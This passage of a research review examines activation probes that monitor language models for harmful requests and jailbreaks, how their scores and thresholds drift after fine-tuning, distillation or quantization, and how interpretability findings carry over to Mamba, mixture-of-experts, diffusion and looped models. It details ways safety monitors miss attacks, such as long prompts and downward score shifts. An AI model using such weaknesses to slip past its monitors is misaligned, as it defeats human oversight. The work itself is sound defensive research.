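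A developer who wants to catch misuse could have a second language model read every request, but this can double the running cost if the second model is about as capable as the first (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe adds very little to the cost because it reads activations that the monitored model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored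 model.

A probe gives each request a score, and the developer must choose a threshold above which the monitor acts. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest. The cascade passed about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade needs two thresholds, so it depends even more on the probe's scores keeping the same scale across versions.

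Probes can fail even when the model stays the same. The simplest linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones. A design that finds the highest-scoring short stretch of text missed 3% of attacks in the very long prompts. The team needed prompts labelled by security experts to build these probes, and it trained each design from 100 random seeds to find the best version. A developer has good reason to avoid repeating this work for every release.

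### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two kinds of routine update. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers at lower precision. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W(new) = W + BA

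Duan started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained linear probes for four properties. The probes detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them (the "refusal" probe). The study covered 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and probe seed.

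| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization with GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
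| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan attributes this to quantization being designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not. Merged and unmerged adapters gave nearly identical results, which supports this explanation because it shows that the damage comes from the change in weights and not from how the developer runs the adapter. However, the 2,520 cells come from two models and, apart from a small check with extra seeds, only four trained adapters per model, so they are not independent tests.

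The damage also depended on the property being probed. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These shares combine fine-tuning and quantization, but only 16 of the 768 drops of that size came from quantization. So at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuned cells for personal information (82%) must have had a drop that large.

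Duan suggests that a detail such as a phone number may occupy directions along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning displaces it more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. Some of the adapters also trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the probe reads. But training that targets a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it, since other adapters trained the models on refusal and the refusal probes barely got worse.

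To test whether the models had lost these properties or only encoded them differently, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Most failures were therefore due to representational drift, in which the model still encodes the property but along a different direction from the one the old probe uses.

### How a direction can turn without the probe failing

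Tsatsos tested larger changes and found much less damage. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's instruction-tuned model. In this table, "new probe" means one trained on the successor itself, and the angle is how far the direction from harmless to harmful requests turned between the base model and the successor.

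| Base model | Old probe on base, AUC | Successor | Old probe on successor, AUC | New probe, AUC | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
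| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

A two-dimensional example shows how a direction can turn by 35° while AUC stays the same. Suppose that the old probe reads only the first axis, and that harmful requests are on average 2 units further along it than harmless ones. Within each class, activations vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the averages are d standard deviations apart along the axis that a probe reads, then

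AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 2, AUC is 0.92. Now suppose that the successor keeps this gap and adds another gap of 1.4 along the second axis. The direction between the averages has turned from (2, 0) to (2, 1.4), which is an angle of 35°. The old probe ignores the second axis, so its AUC is still 0.92. A new probe could use the full distance between the averages, 2.44, and reach 0.96.

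If the direction turned without the gap growing, the distance along the first axis would shrink to 2 × cos 35°, or 1.64, and the old probe's AUC would fall to 0.88. Tsatsos's results look more like the first case. In all eight comparisons, the new probe did better on the successor than the old probe had on the base model, so the successors seem to separate the two classes slightly more clearly. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that new ones achieved, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from their angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights and so can't affect its scores.

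The angle therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a probe still works. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that simulated perturbations equivalent to a drift of about 1° reduced a safety classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. A simple rotation of 1° would preserve 99.98% of the separation, so those perturbations are probably a poor model of further training.

Tsatsos's intervals for the changes in AUC are wide enough to include a loss of 0.045 for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is close to what Duan counts as a large drop. It is also unclear how much of what the probes detect is harmfulness. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words appear in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On XSTest, the probes clearly beat the best classifier that used only the text, which had an AUC of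 0.73. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So the probes respond partly to alarming wording, and a probe that transfers well to a new version may keep this sensitivity too.

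### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless but alarming prompts, although their AUC on OR-Bench had changed by no more than 0.042. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks requests, while a monitor in use compares each score with a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether probes still work after a model is updated. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, and then replaced the model while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. They ran 18 tests, covering 16 updates between publicly released models, two of which they tested on a second dataset as well.

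An update can make a probe's old threshold flag many more harmless requests without changing its AUC. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the means are 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless requests and 37% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15% of harmless requests and 83% of harmful ones. AUC stays at 0.92 because the ranking doesn't change.

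These figures are close to the worst case that Shire and Kim measured, which was the step from the base version of Mistral-7B to its first instruction-tuned version. The false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful requests caught rose from 40% to 79%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. Nearly all requests to a public service are harmless, so a fifteenfold increase in false alarms could make the monitor unusable even though it catches more harmful requests.

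A downward shift is more dangerous. If every score in the example fell by 1.3, AUC would still be 0.92, but the probe would catch only 5% of harmful requests. Something like this happened between the first two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B.

| Update | False alarms after ÷ before | Harmful requests caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
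| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first ratio is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the probes had failed by Duan's criteria.

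CKA can miss the problem as well. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 in every layer tested, yet false alarms roughly tripled.

The spread of the scores matters as well as their mean. If the mean in the example stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5, the probe would flag 6% of harmless requests. To test how much of the change these two quantities explain, Shire and Kim adjusted each old score x to have the new mean and spread:

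adjusted score = μ(new) + [x − μ(old)] · σ(new) / σ(old)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. In 90.5% of 63 tests, the adjusted scores reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. Shifting the mean alone did so in 73%. Shire and Kim registered these predictions before they scored the updates, but the adjustment uses scores from the new model, so it can only explain the change afterwards.

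### Why the three studies differ

Tsatsos's results agree with Shire and Kim's once we separate how well a probe ranks examples from whether its threshold still works. Both studies tested the step from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version. AUC, which measures ranking, rose slightly in each, by 0.017 in Tsatsos's test and 0.004 in Shire and Kim's. But false alarms at the frozen threshold roughly doubled in Shire and Kim's test, so a probe can still rank examples well on the new version when its old threshold no longer works.

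Duan's results are harder to reconcile with those of the other two studies because Duan found large falls in AUC itself. The results differ partly because nearly half of Duan's large drops were in probes for personal information, which the other two studies did not test. But AUC also fell by 0.05 or more in over a third of Duan's cells for harmful requests, and no fall that large occurred in the main tests of the other two.

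The size of the update doesn't explain this. The distilled models had learned from about 800,000 examples written by a stronger model, which is a much larger intervention than training a small adapter. Shire and Kim also trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B and found a median change in AUC of about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's study. They could not explain the difference, since the models, data and amount of training all varied.

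The results may depend on which layers and tokens the researchers read activations from. Duan used six preset layers and the prompt's last token, while the others chose a layer where the probe worked well and averaged over several or all tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, one AUC fell by 0.048, but they also chose the layer again, so the change of token may not have caused the drop.

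The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than the length of training. In Shire and Kim's experiments, 25 steps of training on safety data raised the false-alarm rate to 21 times its target in the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. The damage was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 400. However, each result comes from a single training run.

The effect of an update may also depend on whether it starts from a base model. Shire and Kim found that false alarms changed little in all four later post-training steps they tested, and much more in most updates that began from a base model. This fits the evidence that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights more than preference training does. But they used raw text to test the updates from base models and chat formats to test most of the later steps, so some of the difference may come from the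 format.

Compression was safe in Duan's tests, but a probe's stable AUC does not prove that a compressed model is safe. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 study in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUC even when the compressed model no longer reliably refused them. Pruning, which deletes weights, also lowered the share of requests that this probe flagged at a fixed threshold.

### Repairing a probe

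To repair probes, Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map that converts the new version's activations back into the old version's coordinates. Researchers use the same kind of map to transfer probes between unrelated models. Duan tried this realignment on 216 cells, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half its lost AUC or return to an AUC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Realignment made the probes worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so the improvement depended on a real correspondence between the two versions.

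Realignment does not reliably restore the probe's threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on three groups of nine updates each. With ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 for every update. With a pure rotation, it was off by that much for six of the nine updates in the first group, four in the second and three in the third.

Resetting the threshold is simpler and worked better for this purpose. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold to the score that only 1% of them reach. In the example with a shift of 1.3, the new threshold would be 3.63, and the probe would again catch 37% of harmful requests. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. However, a reset can't help when the probe has become worse at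 ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. For the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful requests after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

Neither repair needs new labels, but resetting the threshold needs stored prompts similar to those the monitor will receive. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous study, *The Base Case* (2026), in which the reset failed when the prompts came from a different population.

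A developer can use the same stored prompts to check whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim counted how many of them crossed the old threshold before and after an update, across 156 combinations of update and layer. This count detected 94% of the cases where false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and correctly indicated no such change in 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria detected only 2% of the cases where false alarms had changed that much.

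Duan also tried to predict, before testing, which probes would fail, so that developers could check those first. The predictor used facts such as the layer, the kind of update and how widely the old probe separated the two classes. For kinds of update that were not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a model that was not in its training data, the advantage was small, at 0.67 against 0.64. The study included only two models, however, which is too few to test this well.

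All of this evidence comes from open models. Shire and Kim consider a scenario in which a developer replaces the model but keeps the same probe and threshold. They say this scenario is an assumption, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

### Probes carried between training checkpoints

Public training checkpoints let researchers follow one probe through a series of successors. *The Base Case* did this with OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B. According to Shire and Kim, its probes kept their rankings, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms drifted. It drifted less when the update started from an already post-trained model. They also describe *Fighting the Drift* (2026), which compared frozen probes with newly trained ones on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen and new probes opened after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment closed much of it but sometimes made the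 probe worse, so Duan's perfect record of repair may not hold more widely.

A new probe can outperform a frozen one even if the frozen one has not got worse, because the later model's activations may contain more information that a probe can use. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), researchers trained new probes for truth at successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model. Post-training lowered it further, whatever the number of labels. A developer who keeps an old probe because its AUC has held steady may therefore miss a considerable improvement from training a new one.

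Probes can read some properties only late in training, or only in larger models. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, followed by distracting text, and trained probes to identify the task assigned to a given name. In models with at least a billion parameters, probe accuracy rose during pretraining and ended at 65% to 71%, while guessing among the listed tasks would give about 17%. In the two smallest models, accuracy stayed close to guessing. A probe trained on an early checkpoint or a small model would therefore have learned little that could be used on a later or larger one.

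Ravulapalli and Chadha also used the probe's readings to steer the model towards the right task. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 2% of errors early in pretraining and 67% at the end. They chose the layer again at each checkpoint, and the probe improved, so the increase doesn't show that the model became easier to steer.

Developers can also use probes to track a model's abilities during training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether it would solve a problem. This cut the time to evaluate OLMo-3 7B from about an hour to three minutes. The average AUC was above 0.75, and probes trained on earlier checkpoints made useful predictions for later ones. But the best probes were small transformers that read activations from many layers. In a test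 on one checkpoint, their average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for linear probes. Their success on later checkpoints is therefore not evidence that any single direction keeps its meaning throughout training.

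## What happens when the architecture changes

Nearly all the successors discussed so far are, like their predecessors, transformers that write text from left to right. A different design may lack the part that a finding describes. Barez and colleagues count this among the field's open problems, because researchers developed most of their methods on ordinary transformers. They report in their survey that researchers have adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to other designs with varying success.

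The evidence comes mostly from small models. Apart from some mixture-of-experts models, the models below have at most about 7 billion parameters, and some have only two or three layers. Leading developers often do not disclose their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell which of these results apply to the most widely used models.

### Recurrent and state-space models

Instead of looking back at all earlier tokens through attention, a recurrent model keeps only a state of fixed size, which it updates after each token. RWKV does this with a simplified form of attention. Mamba, a state-space model, uses a gate Δ that it computes afresh for every token. Reduced to a single number, Mamba's update is

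state(t) = e^(−aΔ) · state(t − 1) + Δ · b · x(t)

where x(t) is the current input, a is a learned positive number, and b controls how the input enters the state. With a = 1, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a gate of 3 keeps only 5%. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own gate. In Mamba-2, groups of channels called heads share one.

Researchers began testing interpretability methods developed for transformers on these models in 2024. Paulo and colleagues tried steering vectors on Mamba, along with the tuned lens, which decodes a middle layer's activations into predicted tokens. As Jiang and Zhang (2026) recount in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Sharma and colleagues adapted a method for finding and editing stored facts and used it to locate facts in Mamba's middle layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted Wang and colleagues' circuit analysis of name completion (IOI). Other studies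 reported circuits that transformers and Mamba share.

Methods that rely on attention heads need a substitute in models without them. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, calculated from Mamba's update rule how much each token influences later ones, and used the result to weight the hidden states. They then selected the parts of the activations that varied most with the gate and multiplied them by 2 or 5 while the model was running. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. They describe the selected parts as a bottleneck through which the model routes information. But in the smallest Mamba they selected 668 of the 768 parts, so the intervention amplified most of a layer and provides little evidence about any particular mechanism.

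Jiang and Zhang ran a more precise test on a pattern in Mamba that has a known counterpart in transformers. Many attention heads in transformers direct much of their attention to the first token of a text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put that weight somewhere. In Mamba, the gate is unusually large on boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Gate values do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the similar pattern must have a different cause.

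To find the units responsible, Jiang and Zhang selected those whose gates responded strongly to the opening marker but not to the other kinds of token they tested. In the largest Mamba-1, ablating these units raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 2.13 nats more than ablating a random set of the same size did. The corresponding difference for attention heads in Pythia-1.4B was 2.22 nats.

In Mamba-2, the same procedure also found heads that mattered. But when Jiang and Zhang chose heads by the size of their activation instead, they got a second set that did at least as much damage. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the second set shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first. The table gives the extra loss in nats for each set, with and without the heads they share.

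| Model and tokens scored | First set | Second set | First set, shared heads left out | Second set, shared heads left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the opening marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the opening marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that the circuit a probe finds for a behaviour may not be the only one. The table supports this conclusion, but less strongly than the small overlap between the sets suggests. The last row is the only one where both sets still do extra damage without the shared heads. In the third row, the second set's effect depends on the 13 heads it shares with the first set.

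The gate also mattered little in Mamba-2. Removing the part of Δ that depends on the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, though this was a fairly mild intervention because each head kept a default gate value. The heads themselves are certainly important. Suppressing the same heads' output raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. When Jiang and Zhang ablated the first set in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the model went from retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials to retrieving it in none. With one random set of the same size ablated, it still succeeded in all 30.

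The link between a strong gate response and the mechanism is much weaker in Mamba-2 than in Mamba-1, even though the models are closely related. Jiang and Zhang suspect the cause is Mamba-2's shared gates, which may force each head to respond to several kinds of boundary. Larger units alone do not explain the difference, because Mamba-1's statistics hardly changed when they grouped its channels at random. The two models also differ in other ways, including their training data. Researchers can check for the problem with little extra work by finding the heads with a second kind of probe and ablating those that only one probe selected.

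### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention heads and the residual stream but replaces each large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not pick. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders still run, because they need only the residual stream, but the results may differ. For example, probes for mathematical correctness failed on GPT-OSS-20B, and OLMoE used different heads for name completion than two ordinary transformers did.

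Activation patching is harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models. Barez and colleagues explain that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers, so researchers struggle to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the rerouting. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, which also gives researchers far more possible routes to search for a circuit.

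*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two five-layer models trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories, to isolate the effect of the design. One was a mixture-of-experts model and the other was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. Both used the same number of parameters per token. A crosscoder trained on both models' third-layer activations explained about 87% of their variance. The paper classified features by their relative length in the two models, counting 18,940 as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model.

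About 82% of the features therefore counted as shared, but this measure compares only the lengths of a feature's two directions. The researchers had forced some features to have the same direction in both models. Many of the other "shared" features had unrelated or opposite directions, and the researchers take this as a sign that crosscoders overstate what the models have in common. This inference is weak because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates anyway. The number of exclusive features is also hard to interpret without a second dense model, trained from another seed, for comparison.

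Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features than the dense model. But the features found only in the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the shared ones, while those found only in the dense model were active less often. On its own, this suggests that the dense model has the more specialised features.

The evidence for specialisation is better in single neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained probes on only the k neurons that best separated examples with the concept from those without it, for k from 1 to 64. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as many, while in dense models a single neuron did much worse. By this measure, neurons were cleaner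 in OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, than in a dense OLMo that uses seven times as many. They were also cleaner in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral, which uses 25%.

However, the test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave these models more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as they acknowledge.

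Experiments on toy models support the same conclusion. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Dense networks packed several features into each dimension, while networks that divided the same total capacity among more experts packed fewer into each. Earlier work found that as a feature becomes rarer or more important, a dense toy model can switch abruptly between ignoring it, packing it in with others and giving it a dimension of its own, but these sharp switches disappeared in networks with several experts. Those networks reconstructed their inputs slightly less well than the dense one, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

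Experts also give researchers a new unit to study. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found that many perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A dense model has no component that corresponds to an expert. Even between two mixture-of-experts models, experts can't be matched by number, because the numbering is arbitrary, as it is for attention heads.

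### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model starts from a text in which mask tokens replace some or all of the words. It predicts the missing words, fills in some of them and repeats, instead of writing from left to right. Each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies measure a model's choice of the next token, such as "yes" or "no". A diffusion model may fill in several positions at once, over many steps, so researchers have to redefine what they measure.

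Developers can save computation by converting an ordinary model into a diffusion model instead of training one from scratch. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two models with their diffusion versions, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and Llama-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. In two of its four tasks, completing a name and naming a year later than a given one, everything the model needs comes before the answer. The other two, building a sum that reaches a target number and filling a gap in the middle of a text, require the model to plan ahead or look at what follows.

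For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest scores under EAP-IG, the approximate method that Tigges and colleagues had used. They also calculated the average depth of the computation:

depth = Σ l · A(l) / Σ A(l)

where A(l) is the total score of the components in layer l. Kong and colleagues report the overlap as a ratio, from which the table gives the approximate number of connections that the original and converted models share.

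| Task | Original model | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Depth before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Qwen | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| | Llama | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| | Llama | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number | Qwen | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| | Llama | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | Qwen | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| | Llama | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

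Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion mostly preserves old mechanisms where the task still suits them and reorganises the rest. The computation moved to much earlier layers only in the two tasks that involve planning or later text, which supports this conclusion. The overlap in connections fits it less well, because Qwen and Dream shared more connections when filling a gap than when completing names, and Llama shared few with its converted version on any task.

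Ablations give some reason to trust the comparison. Removing the shared connections for name completion cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random connections from outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. But the researchers analysed only prompts that both models in a pair got right, about 20% of the prompts for the target-number task. The conversion also changed the training data, not just the objective, so diffusion may not have caused all of the reorganisation.

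Induction heads offer a cleaner comparison. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small transformers with one to three layers, some to predict the next token and others as diffusion models, using the same architecture and data for both. They gave each model a sequence of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much the repetition improved its predictions. In both kinds of model, induction appeared abruptly during training and required at least two layers, as Olsson and colleagues had found for ordinary transformers.

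The diffusion model's mechanism is related to ordinary induction but not the same. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A, a mask and C. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at the mask that A comes before it, and a next-token head records that C comes after it. Both heads record the same information at B. Induction heads in the second layer then match the two positions and copy B to the mask. An ordinary induction head can build its query from the current token, but every mask looks the same, so in a diffusion model the neighbouring tokens have to supply the query as well as the key.

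This works about equally well when the complete copy comes later in the text. In two-layer models, repetition raised the log probability of the right token by 4.13 nats when the complete copy came first and by 4.07 when it came second. When the only visible tokens near the mask were those to its left, the diffusion model did worse than the ordinary one (2.23 nats against 3.46), so its advantage comes from seeing both sides. The head numbers differed between training runs, but the arrangement of heads was the same in all six models that Catruna and Radoi analysed in detail. A researcher who knew about induction heads in ordinary transformers could have predicted much of this circuit, but not the next-token heads, because a model that reads only leftwards has no use for them.

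These models also represent what fraction of the whole text is masked, which has no counterpart in ordinary models. A linear probe could read this fraction from a single position, explaining 82% to 91% of the variance after the first layer's attention, even though the models were not given it directly. Copying the corresponding direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one made the prediction less certain in all six models. On average, this reproduced about 40% of the difference between the two conditions, while a random direction of equal size had little effect.

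### Looped models

A looped model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation without storing more weights. A layer number no longer identifies a single stage of the computation, because layer 5 might run four times for each token.

Findings about the function of attention heads seem to survive this change fairly well. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer's activations settle at their own fixed point. As they settle, the attention heads behave the same way on every pass, and each pass repeats the sequence of stages found in an ordinary model. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, also found that heads keep their roles from one pass to the next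 in eight models. They note, however, that in Blayney and Arroyo's study, layers settled in Huginn and a converted Llama but not in Ouro.

Researchers can easily read a looped model's intermediate predictions, because every pass ends where the model's output layer normally takes over. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of the eight models, the top prediction after the first pass was already the final one for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. But a stable top prediction is a poor guide to whether later passes help. When the researchers scored predictions of the next token in the prompt, where the right answer is known, the basic versions of Ouro did best on the third or fourth pass. They had been trained with four passes, and running two more made their predictions worse. Huginn kept improving throughout.

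Adding noise affected the two designs differently, which these readings alone would not have established. Ouro receives the prompt only once, at the start of the loop, and noise four times as large as its starting activations turned its answers into broken or unrelated text. Huginn reads the prompt again on every pass, and noise fifty times as large left it mostly unaffected. The Jacobian lens, which decodes an activation by its effect on later outputs, also had different results on the two designs. It failed at the boundaries between passes in Ouro and worked across only about two passes in Huginn, according to work by Wang and Reid that Olszowiec and colleagues cite.

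### Reasoning without words

Latent-reasoning models feed a vector from the last layer back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a word. They do this several times before answering. One such model, Coconut, learns this as its developers gradually replace written reasoning steps with these vectors. Another, CODI, learns it by matching the activations of a version that writes out its reasoning.

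Earlier researchers decoded the vectors into words and saw patterns that looked like reasoning. In puzzles about chains of categories, Coconut's vectors seemed to hold several possible routes and gradually narrow them to the right one. In arithmetic, CODI's vectors seemed to store intermediate results.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same patterns in control models built on GPT-2 small. One control went through Coconut's training stages but received fixed learned tokens instead of vectors fed back from the model. It showed the same narrowing of routes. When the researchers kept the feedback but disturbed the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The scratchpad pattern also appeared in a model trained to write out its reasoning.

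These controls refute the claim that the patterns come from feeding vectors back. They don't show that the models ignore the information, since a control might use the same intermediate results. Removing the latent steps tests this more directly, and the table shows the effect on accuracy.

| Model | Category puzzles | Latent steps removed | Arithmetic | Latent steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
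| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages disturbed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut evidently did not need its apparent search through the categories. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached the same conclusion by stopping the latent steps early. They also trained versions of Coconut that could answer with or without latent steps, which did equally well on such puzzles either way. Coconut's advantage over models that answer immediately therefore probably came from its training.

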